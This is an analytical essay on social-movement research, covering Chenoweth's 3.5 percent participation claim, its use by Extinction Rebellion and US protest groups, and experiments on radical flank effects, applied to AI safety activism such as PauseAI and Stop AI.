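In the 2013 talk, Chenoweth explained how visible protests grow by asking the audience to imagine living under a dictator and hearing about a protest that evening. A cautious person who looked out of the window after it began would have reason to stay at home if there were six people in the square, but to join if there were 6,000. The story also shows why a large crowd is weak evidence that turnout caused a movement's success. People join when it looks safe and the movement seems to be winning, so a government that is already collapsing will face bigger crowds.

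In an invented example, 20 movements challenge 20 governments, ten of which are about to collapse anyway. People in those ten countries learn that the police have stopped shooting, and in five of them more than 3.5 percent of the population protests. In the other ten countries, protesting is still dangerous and the crowds stay small. A researcher would find that all five of the largest movements won, although those governments would have fallen without the crowds.

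Real cases are rarely so clear-cut, because crowds can also weaken a government. Commons Library lists three ways they might do this. They disrupt the economy and make it harder to stay in power, they show that many other people share their views, and they persuade officials and soldiers to change sides. In Serbia in 2000, police disobeyed an order to fire on the hundreds of thousands of people converging on Belgrade. One officer explained that he knew his children would be in the crowd, and a smaller crowd would have included fewer children of police officers.

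Success and crowd size have also declined together. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s and less than 34 percent of the time after 2010. Over the same period, average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population to 1.3 percent. That is consistent with size mattering, but Chenoweth also blames governments that have learned to keep their security forces loyal and movements that rely too much on street protests. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes part of the decline to how the movements were organised.

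Street protests may have become a weaker signal of a movement's strength because they are easier to organise. PBS (2023) makes this point about social media, comparing the present with the March on Washington of 1963. The huge crowds in Chenoweth's data usually took months of recruiting and training. A crowd that gathers in a week because of a viral post might be as large but lack the organisation to strike, boycott or come back the next month. However, the falling averages suggest that easier organising has not produced bigger crowds in these campaigns.

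Chenoweth's 2020 paper calls the 3.5 percent figure a descriptive statistic about past movements, and a tendency, not a law. Momentum, organisation and leadership are probably as important as numbers, and a movement often needs them before it can reach 3.5 percent. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached that level.

Chenoweth has also warned that nobody knows whether the pattern will hold once people deliberately aim for 3.5 percent. The earlier movements did not know of the figure, so their turnout reflected their support and organisation. A movement that tries to get 3.5 percent of the population into the streets on one day might spend its money on coach travel and advertising, and could reach the number while being much weaker than the movements in the data.

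### How Extinction Rebellion used the figure

The claim became stronger as it spread. TEDxBoulder's *Erica Chenoweth* (2013), the event's page about the talk, said only that governments facing such numbers had accommodated the movement or, in extreme cases, disintegrated. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, brought the figure to a much wider audience through BBC Future. Transcend's *The ‘3.5% Rule’*, a reprint of his article, also reports that 20 of the 25 largest campaigns in the data were nonviolent, and that 14 of those 20 were outright successes. The campaigns were ranked by number of people, not share of the population, so the other six do not contradict the 3.5 percent claim, though they do show that a very large campaign can fail.

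Matthews, who belonged to Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand while he studied it, collected the group's own versions.

| Year | Who made the claim | Participation needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Chenoweth | 3.5 percent | No campaign had failed |
| 2019 | Robson | About 3.5 percent | Success "appears to be inevitable" |
| 2019 | Extinction Rebellion US | 3.5 percent, over a concentrated period | Governments "inevitably concede or collapse" |
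| 2019 | Notes for Extinction Rebellion's public talk | 1 to 3 percent | Massive social change or the fall of a regime |
| 2020 | Chenoweth | 3.5 percent | Success is likely but not certain |

The notes for the public talk departed furthest from the research, because they lowered the number and also presented success as certain. Volunteers gave this talk to recruit new members, so many recruits probably first heard of the research there. Gail Bradbrook, one of the founders, gave a similar range of 1 to 3.4 percent in a 2019 interview. Chenoweth had said that many campaigns succeeded with less than 3.5 percent participation, but nobody had claimed that campaigns that small always succeeded.

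Roger Hallam wrote in the Guardian in May 2019 that Chenoweth and Stephan's research had helped persuade Extinction Rebellion's founders to organise large-scale law-breaking. In a video he called it "social scientifically illiterate" to say that this could not work. He added that it was happening "in a Western democracy for the first time". Matthews regards this as a contradiction, because if it had never happened in a democracy, no evidence from democracies could support it.

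According to Resilience, Hallam and Rupert Read, a spokesman for the group, also traced the strategy of mass arrests to the American civil rights movement and Indian independence. Chenoweth and Stephan left the civil rights movement out of their data because it sought reform rather than a change of government, and they classed Indian independence as only a partial success.

Matthews thinks the figure spread because it was simple and gave people hope about a frightening problem. By 2020 the TEDx talk had more than 220,000 views, but viewers had to read the book to learn what kind of campaigns the figure described. He compares its spread with that of the mock shantytowns that American students built on campuses in the mid-1980s to make their colleges sell investments linked to South Africa. The tactic spread quickly because it attracted attention and looked effective, but the sociologist Sarah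 Soule found that colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than colleges without them.

Read was the only prominent member of the group whom Matthews found challenging the claim. He told supporters in Sheffield in December 2019 that no movement in a Western industrial democracy had ever tested it. He said the movements that did reach 3.5 percent had been trying to win over their countries and had reached that number as a side effect.

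### From dictatorships to democracies

Matthews mainly objects that Extinction Rebellion took a finding about one kind of struggle and applied it to another. The original data contain no nonviolent campaign from Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. Germany and Poland appear, but as countries under foreign occupation or Soviet domination. Chenoweth had acknowledged this limit in a 2016 radio interview, replying "we don't know yet" when asked in effect whether campaigns for reform had similar success rates.

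Large protests also work differently in a democracy than under a dictator. A dictator who rigs elections hides how unpopular he is, so officials and soldiers can learn it from the size of a crowd. In a democracy, they already know how popular the government is from polls and elections. Extinction Rebellion wanted Parliament to pass laws, so it could win without the London police changing sides. MPs could break with their party's position, but they had more reason to worry about the other 96.5 percent of the public.

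Matthews adds that elected governments can respond to protest more gently, by adopting a few of a movement's demands, offering its leaders a role, or directing its energy into consultations. The British Parliament's climate emergency motion and the weakened freeze resolution of 1983 both fit this description. A dictator can also make concessions, but he cannot easily meet part of a demand that he step down.

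Matthews gives weaker support for his claim that the figure led the group away from better strategies. His alternatives include school strikes, which he calls probably the most successful climate activism of the time, and campaigns for emergency declarations. But the strikes were also mass mobilisations, and Extinction Rebellion campaigned for emergency declarations from the start. He does not show that blocking roads worked less well than lobbying or direct action against fossil fuel companies. His argument does establish that the data give no reason to expect victory at 3.5 percent in a democracy, but not that a protest that large would fail.

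Matthews anticipates the defence that the group could be useful as the radical wing of a wider movement even if its own demands failed. He answers that this was not its plan, because its leaders expected the government to give in to them directly.

### The New Zealand strike of September 2019

New Zealand came as close as any democracy to testing the claim. On 27 September 2019, an estimated 170,000 people joined the climate strike there, which Matthews calls exactly 3.5 percent of the population. In a country of about 4.9 million, 3.5 percent is 171,500 people, and crowd estimates are rarely accurate to within 1 percent, so nobody can say whether the strike reached 3.5 percent. Two weeks later, Greenpeace New Zealand announced that it had and that this was "enough to change our world".

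The strikers were not trying to bring down the government, and it stayed in power. In November, about six weeks after the strike, Parliament passed the Zero Carbon Act, which set a 2050 target of net zero emissions for all greenhouse gases except methane from farming and waste. The government had introduced the bill in May, four months before the strike, and its main parties had already promised such a law, so a list of campaigns that counted the strike as a quick success would be misleading. The strikes earlier in 2019 may have helped build support for the bill, and the September strike may have discouraged last-minute opposition.

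Other changes came late or did not last. Parliament declared a climate emergency in December 2020, more than a year after the strike and so outside the time limit Chenoweth and Stephan used. In 2025 a new government lifted the 2018 ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration. Chenoweth has warned that governments can reverse whatever a 3.5 percent mobilisation wins.

The strike therefore did not refute the claim, because it was not the kind of campaign that Chenoweth and Stephan studied. It was a large, friendly protest addressed to a government that already agreed with much of what the protesters said. It mainly shows that in a democracy a crowd of this size can protest for a day without interrupting ordinary politics.

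### The threshold in Britain and the United States

Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5 percent is about 2.4 million. In the United States, with about 342 million people, it is about 12 million. Chenoweth gave 11 million for the United States in 2013, when the population was smaller. If the threshold were just above Bahrain's 6 percent, it would be more than 4 million people in Britain and more than 20 million in the United States.

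The American figure became a practical goal in 2025. After Trump returned to office, the number appeared in newsletters, podcasts and protest groups' materials, and one organiser told Harvard Magazine that it was "kind of a golden rule". The 50501 movement, which organised the "Hands Off" protests of April 2025, said it was committed to reaching 3.5 percent, after which change would be "inevitable". The much larger "No Kings" protests followed in June and October.

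| Protest | Turnout | 3.5 percent of the population | Share reached, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand climate strike, September 2019 | 170,000 | 171,500 | About 3.5 |
| No Kings, US, June 2025 | 4 to 6 million | 12 million | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| No Kings, US, October 2025 | Nearly 7 million | 12 million | About 2 |
| Largest AI march in London, 2026 | 300 to 900 | 2.4 million | 0.0004 to 0.0013 |
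| AI walkout, US, October 2026 | 1,250 to 2,500 | 12 million | 0.0004 to 0.0007 |

Data journalists estimated the June turnout for No Kings by pooling local counts, while the October figure comes from the organisers, so the rise may be partly due to different counting methods. Even the October crowd would have had to be about 70 percent larger to reach 3.5 percent of the population.

The rule is also hard to apply to the United States, where Trump had won an election and opponents could still vote against his party and challenge him in court. Protesters who believed that he was turning the country into an autocracy could argue that their struggle resembled those in the data more than a climate march did. But Trump's opponents disagreed about what would count as success, whereas the campaigns in the data had a goal that a researcher could mark as achieved or not. If 12 million people marched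 and Trump's party then lost an election, it would be hard to say that the march had decided the result.

AI safety activism is much further from the 3.5 percent threshold. In Britain, the threshold is between about 2,700 and 8,000 times the size of the largest AI safety march in London. Even the million people in PauseAI UK's most ambitious scenario would be only about 1.4 percent of the population.

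The 3.5 percent claim gives these activists no reason to despair either, since most successful campaigns in the data never reached 3.5 percent. The claim has little to do with what they want. A campaign to remove a dictator can win within one country, but PauseAI wants a treaty among governments. A crowd of 2.4 million people in London could put pressure on British ministers but not on the Chinese government or on companies in San Francisco.

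Newer research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking may be more useful to a small movement. They found that pressuring a government's wavering supporters can set off a series of defections, and that movements with few participants have won this way. The cases they studied are struggles against governments, but AI companies also depend on people who could leave. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached a far larger audience than any AI safety march.

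## Whether a radical wing helps or harms the moderates

A disruptive group too small to force a government to act might still help its cause by changing how people see more moderate groups. Sociologists call this influence a radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals increase support for the moderates and negative if they reduce it. Support can mean public approval, donations or influence over politicians, and radicals could increase one while reducing another.

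Whether a group is "radical" or "moderate" depends on the other groups in its movement at the time. In a comment on a study by Social Change Lab, a climate activist from Singapore wrote that standing alone in the street for 15 minutes counts as radical there, because even a solo protest needs police approval.

The usual explanation for a positive effect is contrast. Next to people who damage property, a group that holds marches and collects petitions looks reasonable, even though it has not changed. Radicals could also improve the moderates' bargaining position, since a minister who refuses to meet polite campaigners can expect trouble from the radicals. Radicals also attract news coverage, which may lead more journalists and politicians to ask moderates for their views. The usual explanation for a negative effect is guilt by association, in which people who dislike the radicals assume the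 moderates are much the same.

Surveys can measure contrast and guilt by association, but bargaining often happens in private, so the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. The Singaporean activist began protesting illegally in 2020 so that policymakers would have to deal with radicals as well as moderates. At the time, the government planned to reach net zero emissions at an unspecified date after 2050 and had a carbon tax of $5. About a year after the organising began, the government announced a 2050 target and an $80 tax. The order of events fits the bargaining explanation, but nothing else connects the protest to the decision, and other countries were also tightening their climate targets.

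### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, tested the idea on the American civil rights movement by tracking donations to seven major organisations. The period was 1952 to 1970 according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), but 1957 to 1970 according to the title of his 1984 paper. He counted only money from outside the movement, given by individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of his later book. Donations are a good measure because, unlike survey answers, they cost the donor money.

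Haines found that as radical Black organisations became more active, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The result contradicted a popular belief that the radicals had done the movement more harm than good.

In its summary, Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radicals. By the late 1960s, King's organisation looked moderate beside supporters of Black Power, so the same group could count as radical at first and moderate later.

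The reasons the donations rose are hard to separate. Donors may have responded to the moderates' own victories, or to television pictures of police attacking peaceful marchers. The moderates' success may also cause the radicalism, if radicals turn to disruption because moderates are already attracting more attention and money. Donors are also not typical of the public. A foundation that feared riots might have given more to a moderate organisation while many white voters turned against the whole movement.

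### Radical tactics and radical demands

Experiments avoid reverse causation because researchers decide who reads about the radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments in the United States, with 1,116 and 1,656 participants. The first experiment recruited equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents.

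Everyone in the first experiment read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's demand and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Some participants read that it held marches and teach-ins, and others that it blocked traffic, poured animal blood over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. The second group was the same for everyone and held only peaceful demonstrations.

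The second experiment used climate groups. The radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging oil companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group, which all participants read about second.

| First group's demand | First group's tactics | Animal rights, 7-point scale | Climate, 100-point scale |
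|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Across both demand conditions, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 points in the second, a small effect of about 0.14 standard deviations in each. Participants also saw the moderates' tactics as less radical and identified more with the group, as the contrast explanation predicts. Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

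Most of the gain came when the first group combined radical tactics with a moderate demand. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics added 0.42 points when the demand was moderate and only 0.05 when it was radical. The climate experiment showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance.

In the first experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss four times as large as the moderates' gain. A radical demand cut the group's support by more, from 4.46 to 2.53, without helping the moderates.

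Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. The experiments also compared the effect of a radical second group with that of a moderate one, so they cannot show whether moderates would do better with no second group at all. The climate experiment also showed a trace of guilt by association. Once the researchers controlled for how popular participants thought the moderates were with other people, radical tactics had a negative direct effect on support for the moderates.

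### What happens to the cause

Two of the same researchers had already found that extreme protests can damage a movement. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. It defines extreme actions as those people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme actions. In five, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their previous views.

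Simpson and colleagues found no such damage to the cause. Participants who read about radical tactics were just as willing to cut down on meat, for example. These results do not necessarily conflict with those of the earlier experiments, because all of Simpson's participants also read about a peaceful group, which may have limited the harm.

The largest experiment is less encouraging for both the moderates and the cause. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and compared them with a control group. The preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, reports that the extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies, with larger losses for more extreme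 actions. It found no sign of increased support for a more moderate climate group.

The French team probably didn't miss an effect merely because it was small. If the sample was split evenly into five groups of about 1,600, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations would have been about four times its standard error. The American result may therefore depend on the country or on how researchers present the two groups.

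Results from other recent experiments are also mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about a campaign over sustainable food at a British university (485 participants) and a campaign against fracking in the United States (455). A radical wing increased support for the moderates in the British experiment. In the American experiment, it reduced support for the radicals instead, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

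Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a protest in which activists blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. The extreme protests put people off the activists, but the studies found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement. With samples this small, the researchers could easily have missed a modest drop in support.

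The experiments also differ in how closely they resemble ordinary news. Vandeweerdt's preliminary British study used 100 real articles about disruptive protests and gave more widely read articles a better chance of selection. The people whose identification as environmentalists fell most showed smaller gains in support for environmental policies. The researchers asked twelve colleagues whether the gain in policy support or the loss of identity mattered more. Six leaned towards policy support, one towards identity, and five could not say.

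This loss of identity matters for the moderates because Simpson and colleagues think people support a group largely because they identify with it. Someone who stops calling themselves an environmentalist may still prefer Friends of the Earth to Just Stop Oil but be less likely to join either.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known test using a real protest involved Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022 to stop the government from licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its supporters blocked roads, interrupted sporting events and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. From 7 to 11 November 2022, small numbers of them climbed onto the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic.

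Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance. Through YouGov, it surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and surveyed them again from 14 to 21 November, when 1,415 responded. It measured how aware they were of Just Stop Oil and how much they supported Friends of the Earth, an older environmental organisation that relies on lawful campaigning. Markus Ostarek, who analysed the data, and his colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024, but the figures here come from Social Change Lab's earlier write-up.

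Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. The researchers base their case for a radical flank effect on this link rather than on the overall rise, because the climate summit COP27 overlapped with the protests and could have raised support for any environmental organisation.

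The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth is too weak to explain most of the increase in support. On the survey's scales, each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would raise support by about 0.02 points, but support rose by 0.06. Even if the link is entirely causal, it explains about a third of the rise, or less than one percentage point. This calculation could understate the effect, because 87 percent of people said they already knew of Just Stop Oil, and a new protest might have influenced them without changing their answer.

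The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, so it cannot rule out other causes. People who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit. Social Change Lab answers that such people should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to support for those policies. This makes the summit a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out exaggeration by respondents. About 60 percent of them claimed to have heard of an organisation that the researchers had invented, and people who like to seem well informed may also express more approval of respectable charities.

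The survey may also have created some of the contrast by describing the two organisations one after the other. In everyday life few people think about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth together.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to more approval of Friends of the Earth, but not to more willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for it. Social Change Lab had found an increase in willingness to act after Just Stop Oil's campaign against oil depots in April 2022. Social Change Lab suggests that people saw disrupting the oil industry as more legitimate than disrupting drivers, but this comparison rests on two campaigns that differed in other ways.

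### Attention and its costs

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that Just Stop Oil received far more coverage than larger, milder groups in British newspapers from March 2022 to March 2025. Extinction Rebellion's lawful gathering in April 2023 drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but received less coverage than Just Stop Oil's disruptions that month. If newspapers give climate protest limited space, radicals may take coverage from the moderates.

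Some of the attention reached the issue itself. Articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a rise in coverage of Just Stop Oil. But in a survey of 250 people in July 2023, only 17 could describe the group's demand reasonably accurately. In the months when coverage was heaviest, newspapers wrote mostly about the protesters and the disruption.

Opponents also tried to discredit moderates by linking them to radicals. When the Labour Party proposed banning new oil and gas licences, the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Between May and July 2023 public opinion moved from support for a ban to opposition, mostly because Conservative voters changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's arguments about energy security rather than to Just Stop Oil, since few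 people knew what the group was asking for. By February 2025 more people again supported a ban than opposed it.

The radicals' unpopularity did not destroy support for the policy. Only 16 percent of the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, but 82 percent considered climate change an important issue. Labour continued with the ban in government, and Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have acted differently without the group, and that it is still unclear whether the group helped or harmed other climate groups.

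Stricter protest laws can harm moderates even when public opinion does not change. Ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher restrictions on protest. Those laws can also apply to peaceful groups, although the police used them mainly against Just Stop Oil.

In Germany, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied the relationship between radicals and moderates over a longer period than an experiment can cover. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, they analysed 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to rate how favourably each text described Fridays for Future. They then compared what followed coverage of Last Generation, whose members blocked roads, with what followed coverage of Fridays for Future.

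When coverage of Last Generation had risen within the previous 30 days, news articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the comparison predicted. Comments in left-leaning outlets were also more favourable, but comments in right-leaning outlets were less favourable. None of these patterns lasted. The only detectable longer-run effect was that comments in left-leaning outlets were less favourable.

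The split between left and right suggests that each explanation may be correct for different people. Readers who already like the cause may contrast the two groups, while those who dislike it may lump them together. Simpson and colleagues found no such split between American parties, but their participants had not been exposed to months of hostile headlines. People who write comments also differ from the general public. In right-leaning outlets, 88 percent of comments were unfavourable to Fridays for Future, compared with 35 percent or less of articles.

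### Armed wings

Most climate radicals stop well short of violence against people. Chenoweth and Schock's 2015 paper is the main test of whether armed challenges affect the outcomes of mass non-violent campaigns taking place at the same time. Simpson and colleagues cite it as finding no evidence of an effect in either direction.

A lack of effect on average could hide cases where an armed wing frightened a government into talks and others where it gave the army an excuse to shoot. Chenoweth and Schock also warned that earlier research reflected biases in the choice of cases. Historians may credit an armed wing for a movement's success or blame it for a failure. The result is weak evidence about the effect of a single violent act in a democracy, because a campaign to overthrow a government differs greatly from an attempt to win votes in parliament.

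### Direct action against AI companies

AI safety activism has a small radical wing. Stop AI, a separate group from the marchers of Stop the AI Race, has blockaded AI companies, and its activists have gone on hunger strike. Pull the Plug disrupts industry events in Britain. In April 2026 the movement had to respond to a violent attack, which PauseAI condemned.

No study appears to have measured how any of this affected support for PauseAI or for more moderate policy groups. Research on other movements gives conflicting predictions.

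| Research | Prediction for moderate AI groups |
|---|---|
| Haines | More donations from outside the movement |
| Simpson and colleagues | A small gain after blockades, none from more radical demands alone |
| *The activist's dilemma* | Less support for the cause after blockades |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | No gain, and less support for AI laws |
| Social Change Lab | Slightly more approval but no more volunteers |
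| Mayrhofer and colleagues | A brief gain among sympathisers and a loss among opponents |
| Chenoweth and Schock | No consistent effect from armed violence |

People can contrast a radical group with a moderate one only if they know both. Half of Britons supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests, and nearly everyone said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. PauseAI had a few hundred marchers in London. Many people would first hear about it in a report that also covered a blockade, so they would have no earlier impression to protect it from guilt by association. Social Change Lab itself suggests that the positive effect probably works best in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is clearer.

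PauseAI could also be the radical group in the comparison. Its demand for a pause goes further than most proposed AI laws, but its marches are lawful. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a radical demand without radical tactics did not help the moderates. So PauseAI's marches would probably do little to make a policy institute that wants safety testing look more reasonable. A blockade by Stop AI might do more, but it would make Stop AI unpopular.

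The choice of target may matter. Protests at AI companies' offices and conferences resemble the oil depot protests of April 2022 more than those on the M25, because they mostly disrupt the industry. If Social Change Lab is right about legitimacy, blockading AI offices should provoke less anger than blocking roads. But in the French experiment, extreme tactics lowered support for the activists, and one of the actions was the occupation of an office building, so targeting a company may reduce the backlash without preventing it.

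Hunger strikes fit neither theory well. They mainly harm the striker and do not stop anyone from getting to work, so they fall outside the definition of extreme action in *The activist's dilemma*. For the same reason, they may do little to make other groups look moderate. They might attract attention and show how serious the strikers think the danger is, but none of these studies tested a hunger strike.

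Pull the Plug is harder to separate from the moderates because it organised the February 2026 London march with PauseAI UK. A joint march brings in more people but also makes it easier for opponents to blame PauseAI UK for Pull the Plug's disruptions.

The April 2026 attack is the clearest case for moderates keeping their distance from radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect that moderates could strengthen the contrast by publicly separating themselves from radicals, while opponents could weaken or reverse it by tying the two together. By this reasoning, PauseAI was right to condemn the attack even if few people had connected the group with it. The condemnation could also have introduced some people to PauseAI through news of violence. Expert groups with the same donors could be blamed too, as Leicht had warned.

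Events since the blockades, hunger strikes and attack show little about whether they helped or harmed PauseAI. The group was still short of money in mid-2026, so they had not brought in enough donations to solve its problems. But donors might have given even less without them, or given to policy institutes instead. The surge of volunteers in September shows that the group could still recruit after the attack, though the attack could have put off other volunteers.

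Researchers could run a version of Haines's test with monthly donation records for PauseAI and several policy groups. They would need to compare the months before and after April 2026 and separate small donors from the few large ones, whose decisions could hide changes in everyone else's giving.

A survey experiment could test contrast more directly. Each respondent would first read about a Stop AI blockade, a lawful march by another group, or an unrelated subject. Everyone would then read the same description of PauseAI, half of them immediately and half a week later. The unrelated story would show whether PauseAI does better when no other group is mentioned, and the delay would show whether contrast lasts more than a few minutes. Detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would take about 800 people in each of the six groups, or 4,800 in all.
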